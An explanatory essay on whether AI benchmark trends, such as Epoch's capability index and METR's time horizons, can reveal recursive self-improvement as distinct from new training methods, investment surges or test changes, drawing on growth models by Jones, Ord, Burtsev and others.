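# Benchmark signatures that distinguish recursive self-improvement from other causes of AI acceleration

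## The question and the measures

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that AI systems can help build better AI systems, which in turn help more. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme form of it, in which a machine designs better machines and so sets off an "intelligence explosion". The idea was theoretical for decades, but AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next models. The obvious way to check whether this help already shows in the speed of AI progress is to look at benchmark scores. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Researchers test new models on the same benchmarks as older ones and plot the results against time.

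Those scores have risen faster since 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts the rise in its index of general capability at 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 points a year for models of the older type. At one laboratory, Anthropic, the pace seems to have picked up again from late 2025, according to findings by the evaluation nonprofit METR that The Indian Express relayed in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

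At least four causes could bend a curve upwards in this way. One is a feedback loop in which AI capability speeds up AI research, which raises capability further. A second is the discovery of a better training method, which raises scores even if no AI helped to find it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, were the first models with reasoning training, the term used here for reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through long chains of steps. A third is more money for chips and staff. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies (leaving out Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in 2026 up to the time he wrote. A fourth is a change in the tests. Evaluators retire easy tasks and add hard ones, and this can itself bend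 the curve.

These causes can occur together, and several did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points to heavier reinforcement learning, more computation spent on each answer and models that write out their reasoning, all within the same few months. Which causes the record can separate depends on how its two main measures work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-run progress because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100% (called saturation), which hides real differences between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks in a single statistical fit. The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. If enough students took more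 than one exam, testers can work out which exams were hard, and a middling mark on a hard exam can then count for more than a high mark on an easy one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to a growing set of results. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. The formula that ties them together is

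expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit that estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives a range of plausible values for each. The fit does not use release dates or computing power, so it cannot build an assumed bend into the curve.

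Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's units. Adding ten to every capability C and difficulty D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. The effect of a point on the expected score depends on the benchmark. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. Moving from ECI 145 to 150 raises the expected score from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 49% to 59% on WeirdML.

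Epoch AI explains that the absolute slope of the index is arbitrary and only relative changes in slope are meaningful. A rate of "14 points a year" therefore means little by itself, but the ratio of 14 to 6, about 2.3, would be the same with any other choice of anchors.

Individual scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives o1-mini a score of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. That five-point range equals about four months of progress at the recent pace. Epoch also refits the index when new results arrive, which can change the scores of old models. A more serious limitation is that the index combines many abilities into one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a software-engineering benchmark and fell short on a test involving images, so a laboratory that concentrates on coding can gain or lose points depending on which benchmarks the index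 includes. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models.

### The time horizon

METR's measure has a more tangible unit, human working time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), with tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the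 shorter length at which the model should succeed 80% of the time.

The curve has the same logistic form as the one behind the ECI, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives its average slope as roughly 0.6 per doubling of length, so each doubling multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55. Moving from 50% to 80% success raises the odds from even to four to one. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task length has to be halved 2.3 times, to about a fifth of the original. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about two.

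The 80% horizon is a weak check on the 50% horizon because both come from the same two-parameter curve. METR (2026) notes that improving on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the fitted curve flattens.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work unattended, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks much faster than humans do. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon of about two hours does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

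The estimates for recent models are very uncertain. METR's note puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Most of the longer tasks lacked human timings, and the note cites a warning from Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are systematically off. By May 2026 METR was calling any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update published that November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. However, adding tasks at the top of the range can make a change in measurement look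 like a change in progress.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon, and a linear fit explains 85% of the variation among models. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Linear growth in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

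### Shapes of growth

Suppose METR tested the best model every six months and the first reading was 10 minutes. The table shows several ways the series might continue and the matching ECI gains, assuming five points per doubling. The figures are invented.

| Shape | Time horizon in minutes, every six months | ECI points gained in each interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
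| Level shift | 10, 20, 40, 320, 640, 1,280 | 5, 5, 15, 5, 5 |
| Slope change | 10, 20, 40, 160, 640, 2,560 | 5, 5, 10, 10, 10 |
| Stepped-exponential, with both | 10, 20, 40, 320, 1,280, 5,120 | 5, 5, 15, 10, 10 |
| Superexponential | 10, 20, 48, 138, 478, 1,981 | 5, 6.3, 7.6, 8.9, 10.3 |

A level shift is a one-time jump after which the old rate of progress resumes. A slope change is a lasting change from one steady rate to another. Stepped-exponential growth is exponential growth with one or more level shifts or slope changes, so it forms straight segments on a log scale. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate itself keeps rising, so the log-scale curve bends upwards throughout. In the table's last row, the growth factor starts at 2 and increases by a fifth each time.

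Some equations for superexponential growth reach infinity at a finite date. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intelligence explosion" only for that case. Other superexponential growth, including the series in the table, stays finite at every date.

Six good readings might not be enough to distinguish the slope change from the superexponential series. The two differ by at most a factor of 1.4 in the table, while METR's error bars have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction (somewhat less when comparing one model with another).

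### Competing definitions of recursive self-improvement

Writers disagree on what would count as recursive self-improvement. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) surveyed the terms used from Good's 1965 paper to the middle of 2026 and found that most were used only by the author who coined them. "Recursive self-improvement" is among the few that caught on, but people use it to mean different things. Cunningham and his colleague Parker Whitfill sort these meanings in a METR note. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any feedback from AI capability to AI improvement. A stricter usage requires feedback strong enough to make growth superexponential. The strictest requires full automation. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reserve the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no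 human help, and write that AI has not reached that point.

The choice of definition can decide whether recursive self-improvement is under way before anyone looks at data. Under the loosest definition, it is already happening and is unremarkable, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Full automation concerns who does the work, so establishing it requires looking inside a laboratory, and it does not determine the pace of progress. Good believed an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress could still slow in a fully automated laboratory if each new idea is enough harder to find than the last. Progress could also accelerate without full automation, as in the "prosaic" version Clark has described, in which AI compounds the productivity of laboratories that people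 still run.

The useful question for reading benchmark records is therefore how strong the feedback is. Cunningham and colleagues define that strength as an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of research progress rises when the accumulated results of past research grow by one percent, summed over every loop that connects the two. When the elasticity is above 1, doubling the accumulated results more than doubles what research adds each year, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their definition holds outside inputs such as staff and computing power fixed. Nobody has held those inputs fixed across a whole industry. Staff and computing power both grew throughout the years the scores cover, so an upward bend in the curve doesn't directly show self-sustaining acceleration.

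### What counts as a signature

A signature of feedback is an observation that is likely if a feedback loop is driving progress and unlikely if something else is. The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose someone gives a feedback loop a 25% chance of being the main cause of a speed-up, then sees a pattern that has an 80% probability if it is and 60% if it is not. By Bayes' rule, her estimate rises only to about 31%. If the pattern had only a 10% probability under the other causes, her estimate would rise to about 73%.

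Faster growth since 2024 is weak evidence of recursive self-improvement. A feedback loop would produce it, but so would reasoning training or a surge of investment, and a change in the test tasks can produce it with no change in the models. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses a mathematical model of AI research to conclude that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that improvements are amplifying themselves. Plenty of chips and researchers can produce fast progress even when feedback is weak. A process that has only just passed the threshold for self-amplification amplifies so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary acceleration, so steady scores are also poor evidence against feedback.

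Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which in turn makes better models. Cunningham and colleagues model this as an economic feedback loop. It can accelerate progress even if AI contributes nothing to research, so isolating the research loop requires estimating how much of the gain the extra computing power would have produced anyway.

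## How a feedback loop would change the growth of capability

Most of the recent work on recursive self-improvement starts from Charles Jones's 1995 economic model of how research builds on its own results. With a few changes, the model shows how an AI feedback loop would affect the growth of capability, and why a strong loop and a weak one can look alike for some time.

### The Jones model of research

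Let A be the accumulated results of research. Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency for A, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2 (a language model from 2019).

Jones's equation gives the rate at which new results arrive. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

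dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the staff to double its rate of discovery. β is positive because researchers find the easy ideas first.

Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate proportional to L^λ / A^β. With a fixed staff, that rate falls as A rises. It stays constant only if the staff keeps growing. If staff grows n percent a year, efficiency can grow λn/β percent a year. Efficiency in a field that keeps hiring at a steady percentage rate will therefore follow a straight line on a log scale, even with no help from AI.

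In this model, a 1% rise in A raises the rate of discovery by (1 − β)%, so the feedback strength is 1 − β, which is below 1. Other loops can add to it, and F is the total. If F is constant and outside inputs are fixed, dA/dt is proportional to A^F, and each doubling of A takes 2^(1−F) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Feedback strength F | Months for each successive doubling | Result |
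|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Progress slows |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Progress accelerates, and the equation reaches infinity after 41 months |

Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that F is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. Estimates of F from the history of AI software are also below 1 unless another feedback loop is included.

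### Adding AI to the research

AI can create that other loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems expand the effective research workforce, and this workforce builds better AI systems, which expand it further.

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the new loop has two steps. Better algorithms raise AI capability, and more capable AI raises the rate at which researchers find better algorithms. The effects multiply along the loop, and the result adds to the feedback that Jones's model already had:

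F = (effect of A on discovery) + (effect of A on capability) × (effect of capability on discovery)

Each effect is an elasticity, like F itself. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%. The AI loop contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so F is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and progress still slows if outside inputs stop growing. If models become more useful to researchers and the effect of capability on discovery rises from 0.8 to 1.4, the loop contributes 0.7, F becomes 1.1, and progress accelerates.

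Capability has no natural unit, but the product of the two effects doesn't depend on which unit is chosen. If stretching the scale doubles one effect, it halves the other. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the AI loop below the threshold so far, because it estimates that each ECI point raises research productivity by about 9%, when 15% is required.

Other writers start from the point where AI does all the research. If AI works as well as a human researcher, the number of AI researchers equals the available computing power times A, since more efficient AI means more copies on the same chips. A 1% rise in A then raises L by 1%, which adds λ to the feedback strength. F becomes 1 + λ − β, and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Ord points out that A measures efficiency here, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour with no change in intelligence.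 He considers it something of a lower bound, because a laboratory could also make its models smarter.

This calculation assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many interdependent tasks, and defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do and efficiency as the amount of work it does on them per unit of compute.

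Both have to improve quickly for acceleration to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do hold everything else up. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more and more tasks. Tadepalli expresses the two conditions as returns that must both exceed 1:

efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − s)β)

When A rises by 1%, AI does η percent more work per unit of compute, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. The parameter s, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. In the long run, the smaller return determines the outcome. In this model, the share of tasks that AI can do approaches 100% but never reaches it, so acceleration doesn't require full automation.

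Tadepalli estimates both returns from past trends, including the growth of METR's time horizon. The capability return is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the efficiency return is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving. Acceleration sustained itself in 0% of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, so better data could raise or lower the 49% considerably. The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for training or experiments could still prevent the acceleration.

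### Burtsev's reproduction number

Epidemiologists ask how many new infections each infection causes. Burtsev asks a similar question about improvements in AI. A small improvement gives researchers better tools, which speeds up the next round of research. It also uses up one of the easier ideas, which slows the next round down. His reproduction number compares the two effects:

R = χa / σ

The potential gain, a, is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ is the part of this gain that survives testing, review, training and deployment. It can be high in a laboratory where people remain closely involved, provided they evaluate AI-generated work efficiently, and low in a highly automated laboratory whose results keep failing tests. Hardening, σ, is the rate at which research gets more difficult as capability advances.

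If a small improvement raises the pace of research by 1.5% through better tools and lowers it by 1% because the remaining ideas are harder, the ratio of the two effects, R, is 1.5. The benefit of each improvement grows from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1.

With constant effects and no delay, R passes 1 exactly when F does, so this is the same condition as before. Hardening in Jones's model is β, which equals 1 minus the direct effect of A on discovery. In the example with a direct effect of 0.4, hardening is 0.6, so an AI loop of 0.4 gives an R of 0.67 and a loop of 0.7 gives 1.17.

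More money and staff can make progress much faster without changing R. A laboratory that doubles its research speed builds better tools twice as fast, but it also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast. In Burtsev's simplest model, speed multiplies both the gain and the hardening, so it cancels out of the ratio R. In practice, extra compute could also raise R by strengthening the gain or by helping more AI-generated work reach the next model.

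An improvement can feed back only once it is part of a working successor, which takes time. Burtsev calls this delay τ. Imagine that a laboratory has a small lead over where it would otherwise have been. However fast it works, that lead can't multiply by more than R in each cycle, which caps its growth rate at

ln R / τ

With an R of 1.5 and a six-month delay, the cap is 0.81 a year, so the lead can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Under Burtsev's equation, extra research speed has diminishing returns. At a research speed where hardening alone would erode a lead at a rate of 1 a year, the lead grows at 0.29 a year. Doubling the research speed raises this to 0.43, and a tenfold increase raises it to 0.68. Further spending cannot raise it above 0.81 unless the laboratory shortens its cycle or raises R.

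### Five scenarios

Burtsev simulated the model with several strengths of feedback. Capability starts at 0 and can't pass 1, the limit of the current research paradigm. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. Hardening is 2/(1 − x), where x is the current capability, so research gets harder as capability nears the limit. The fraction of the gain that reaches the next model starts at one half and rises towards 1. The delay is six months. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a timeline he chose to fit expert surveys.

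| Scenario | Potential gain a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weakly self-amplifying | 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The peak values of R are calculated from his formula. Even the weakest feedback, with R far below 1 throughout, brings ASI forward by about 22 years. It brings AGI forward by less than three years, because the effect builds up as capability advances. Two worlds that reach AGI at fairly similar dates could therefore reach ASI at very different ones. Feedback never raises the ceiling in these scenarios, and R ends up below 1 in all of them as the remaining ideas run out.

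The table is useful for the pattern it shows, but its years are not forecasts. No one has directly measured the gain, the hardening or the fraction of AI-generated work that reaches the next model, and Burtsev picked values that would produce a range of outcomes.

He also considers several laboratories that learn from each other. An advance at one can improve the tools at another, whose work later helps the first. For instance, if two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and an effect of 0.5 on each other, the R of the pair is 1.2, which is enough to sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. A study of a single company could miss this effect.

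His simulations of such networks help separate effort from feedback. In one, rival blocs put in 20% more effort than the baseline but exchange ideas slowly. In another, laboratories share their advances freely but put in 20% less effort. The rival blocs reach AGI first, after 9.0 years against 9.8, but the open network gets from AGI to ASI faster, in 2.8 years against 4.5. The open network also has a shorter delay, so sharing may not account for the whole difference.

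### A formula for the path

The scenarios need a computer, but a simpler case has an exact solution. Assume that there is no delay and that the realized gain and the hardening are both constant. Let k be the gain minus the hardening, and let r be the research speed at the start. Each unit of capability then changes the speed by a constant percentage, and Burtsev's equation reduces to

dx/dt = r · exp(kx)

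To solve it, move the terms in x to one side, which gives exp(−kx) dx = r dt. Integrating from x = 0 at time zero gives (1 − exp(−kx)) / k = rt. Rearranging gives the path:

x(t) = −(1/k) · ln(1 − rkt)

If k is positive, x grows faster and faster and reaches infinity at time 1/(rk). If k is zero, x grows linearly. If k is negative, x keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Burtsev's x is the average log reduction in the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, so linear growth in x means exponential growth in A, and a positive k corresponds to a feedback strength of 1 + k.

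The table applies the formula to a scale like the ECI, with a starting speed of 14 points a year. In the third row, each extra point raises the speed by about 2%. The fourth row has no net feedback, but growing budgets and staff raise the research speed by 32% a year.

| Case | 6 months | 1 year | 18 months | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening exceeds gain (k = −0.02) | 6.6 | 12.3 | 17.5 | 22.2 | 30.5 |
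| Gain equals hardening (k = 0) | 7.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| Gain exceeds hardening (k = 0.02) | 7.5 | 16.4 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 91.6 |
| k = 0, with growing outside inputs | 7.5 | 16.2 | 26.1 | 37.5 | 65.8 |

The third row reaches infinity after about three years and seven months. After 18 months, though, it is only about one point ahead of the row in which all growth comes from money and staff, which is far less than the uncertainty in a typical ECI score. The two rows separate clearly in the third year if nothing else changes.

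Differentiating the equation shows that the acceleration equals k times the square of the speed. If k is 0.02, the acceleration is about 0.7 points per year squared at a speed of 6 points a year, and about 3.9 at 14 points a year. A burst of investment could therefore reveal feedback that was already present but too weak to detect. Because the investment and the acceleration would coincide, observers might attribute all of the acceleration to the investment.

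### Cycle time and vertical asymptotes

Ord calls growth singular if it reaches infinity on a particular date, which gives its path a vertical asymptote. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, but the equations could still describe much of the climb before something else intervenes. He examines when such an asymptote is possible and concludes that common models make it seem easier to produce than it is.

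With a smooth equation dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). Growth is singular if that integral is finite. For f(A) = A^F, it is finite whenever F is above 1, so in that family all superexponential growth is singular. Other functions behave differently. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A · log A

Here the integral is infinite. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows as an exponential of an exponential. This growth is always superexponential, but A remains finite at every date. It could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. In a footnote, Ord notes that Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 because it avoids the asymptote.

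That middle ground is narrow when the equation is smooth, but much wider when the model includes development cycles. Suppose a cycle takes six months and capability A becomes A + A² at the end of each one. Starting from 2, capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two years, about 3.3 million. The corresponding smooth equation reaches infinity after three months. The stepwise version never does, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

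An asymptote therefore requires cycle times that shrink towards zero. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers took two years to double the speed of computers, the faster computers would let them double it again in one year, and again in six months. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit within four years.

Ord proves that singular growth requires the cycle times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an infinite one. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, and there is no asymptote even if capability multiplies by an astronomical factor every cycle. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and adding only 1/n to capability in the nth cycle is enough to produce an asymptote. This is consistent with Burtsev's limit of ln R / τ, which caps the growth rate of a lead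 as long as τ stays above some minimum.

Ord thinks it very likely that each round of improvement has a minimum duration. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing better pretraining takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but the scaffold is such a small part of the system that redesigning it probably brings only limited gains while the model stays the same.

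A minimum cycle time would change the shape of an intelligence explosion. If each cycle multiplied capability by the same factor, growth would begin as an exponential at the pace of human research. It would speed up while AI shortened the cycles, then settle into a much faster exponential once they could get no shorter. Eventually it would level off near some ceiling. On a log scale, growth before the ceiling would look like a straight line, a bend and a steeper straight line. If only a few models were released during the bend, it would be very hard to distinguish from an ordinary change in slope. This pattern is therefore compatible with strong feedback, but a new training method can also produce it.

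### Why acceleration may be temporary

Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't have to last. F can rise above 1 and fall back again, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

The gains from a feedback loop can shrink because AI helps with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Halving the compute used by the second process reduces the total from 100 to 75. Two more halvings reduce it to 62.5 and then 56.25. The first halving improves overall efficiency by a third, but the third improves it by only a ninth. However much AI improves the second process, the total never falls below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double.

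Limited room for improvement has a similar effect. If the low-level programs that run on AI chips use 50% of the hardware's potential, perfecting them can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take more to test. The first visible effects of feedback may therefore come from the parts of AI development that will reach their limits soonest.

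Scarce inputs can also end a spurt. AI may write code faster than laboratories can find the computing power to run experiments, or leave human researchers with more decisions than they have time to make. Data can run short too. Capability then has less effect on discovery, and F shrinks. The standard models don't capture some of this because their diminishing returns slow progress without ever stopping it. Ord attributes this to the simplicity of their equations, since slightly more flexible ones can easily produce growth that levels off.

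After a spurt, progress could return to its old rate, leaving a level shift in the scores. A one-time improvement in training would produce the same shift. In Burtsev's model, a scientific breakthrough can extend the limit of the paradigm, which immediately raises R and can start another spurt. Several bursts separated by calmer periods would therefore be consistent with feedback, but also with a series of human discoveries.

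### Fast progress as evidence

Burtsev's own equations offer a way to test his claim that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

How soon AGI arrives is not enough to identify a feedback loop. Quadrupling research effort in his scenario without feedback brings AGI after 6 years, sooner than the 8.4 years of the transient takeoff, in which R peaks at about 2.1. But the high-effort scenario then needs another 18 years to reach ASI, compared with 2.7 in the transient takeoff, because extra effort shortens both stages by the same factor, whereas feedback shortens the later stage more.

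The weakly self-amplifying scenario shows that self-amplification doesn't require fast progress. R is above 1 while capability moves from about 0.11 to 0.30. In a calculation that leaves out the six-month delay for simplicity, the pace of progress rises by less than 2% over that range and stays between 91% and 100% of its starting value all the way to AGI. Even a perfect record of capability would look like an almost straight line. Without feedback, the pace would have dropped to 25% of its starting value by the same point.

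In this case, the only visible effect of feedback is that progress doesn't slow down when it otherwise would have. To notice this, an observer would have to know how quickly research was getting harder, which the scores don't measure.

The claim holds up well for speed and mild acceleration, but it is less convincing for large, long-lasting acceleration. In the rapid transition, progress from AGI to ASI takes under six months. The same progress otherwise takes 72 years in the model, and no plausible growth in budgets would shorten it that much. The acceleration in public scores is far less extreme.

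Even a direct measurement of F above 1 would not settle the longer-term outcome. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, so Ord treats a measurement over a limited range as modest evidence. He recommends also tracking how feedback strength changes and how far laboratories can shorten their cycles. Burtsev would check whether each gain in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next one. Both approaches require benchmark scores and data from inside the laboratories.

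## What other causes would leave in the same record

To tell feedback apart from other causes of a bend in the scores, observers should write down each cause's expected effect on the record before they look at the data, because almost any curve will seem to fit a favoured explanation afterwards. Economics offers a precedent for writing down predictions in advance.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

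*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) proposes a set of signs that would appear if the economy were approaching a "singularity", a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy and growth rises rapidly. If computers and software can easily replace workers, firms will use more computers and software as they get cheaper, and some of the extra output will pay for still more computers. Several economic statistics should then move together.

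The table follows the summary in a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*. "Capital" means machines, buildings and software.

| Expected near a singularity | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It is slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It rises by about 0.5 points a year, so this would take roughly a century |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Prices outside computing are falling slowly |
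| The capital stock grows relative to output | It is slowly shrinking relative to output |
| Information technology dominates the capital stock | Its share is rising, but would need more than a century |
| Wage growth speeds up | It is slowing |

The article's introduction, reposted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near but that the tests could give early warning of one.

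Productivity growth could speed up for many reasons unrelated to computers replacing workers. A simultaneous rise in capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital would be much harder to explain another way. Benchmark scores, like productivity, could rise faster for many reasons. The closest equivalent to information technology's share of capital is the share of research resources that laboratories spend on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But a 100-fold rise could take the share from 0.01% to 1%, and outsiders have almost no data on its actual size.

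Nordhaus's dates deserve less weight than his list. He calculates them by dividing the remaining distance by today's speed, which assumes that the speed won't change, when the question is whether it will. One participant in the forum discussion also objected that the method relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data. A feedback loop inside a few AI companies could also run for some time before it showed up in national wage statistics.

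### Signatures of four causes

The next table applies Nordhaus's approach to AI scores. It assumes a scale like the ECI, on which steady progress forms a straight line.

| Cause | Shape | Timing | Breadth across skills | Relation to inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | The rate keeps rising if feedback strength stays above 1; weaker feedback only offsets a slowdown | Starts after AI gives researchers real help, plus the time needed to build a new model | Probably strongest at first in skills used for AI research | Progress outruns what growth in staff and compute would predict |
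| New training method | A level shift, sometimes followed by a steeper stretch, then a return towards the old rate | Starts with the first models that use the method | Strongest in the skills that the method trains | The jump needs little extra compute; the steeper stretch follows compute spent on the method |
| Investment surge | A slope change that lasts while inputs keep growing faster than before | Follows spending after a lag | Broad, unless the money goes to particular skills | Follows total compute and staff |
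| Change of tests or training targets | A level shift or a slope change | Coincides with the change | Confined to the skills that evaluators or laboratories newly emphasise | Needs no change in total inputs |

No single column is enough to identify the cause of an acceleration. For example, a new training method and a feedback loop could both improve coding more than other skills, and a surge in funding and a change of tests could produce identical slopes.

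The timing of an acceleration can rule out a cause more firmly than its shape can, because AI can't have sped up research before it was useful to researchers. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of AI's benefit to engineers at that time were not conclusively above zero. The faster trend in public scores began in 2024, so a research feedback loop probably didn't start it, though one could have helped sustain it later.

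### A new training method

OpenAI's o1 shows how a training method can produce a level shift. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1 with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, from which it differed mainly in its reasoning training. o1 did far better on difficult science questions and competition mathematics without using a lot more training compute.

The gains from a new method can continue for a while after the initial jump. Laboratories usually try a method with little compute and then scale it up, which they can do very quickly while the method uses a small share of total training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) applies this to reasoning training. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1 and came out only four months later, while total training compute was growing about fourfold a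 year. Once reasoning training takes up much of the total, it can't keep growing faster than the total.

Reasoning training had limited room for rapid growth. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores similar to o1's, used about 6 × 10²³ calculations and cost roughly $1 million. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶, at least 170 times as many. If reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close a gap of that size in seven to eleven months. Epoch AI therefore expected the growth to slow by about 2026.

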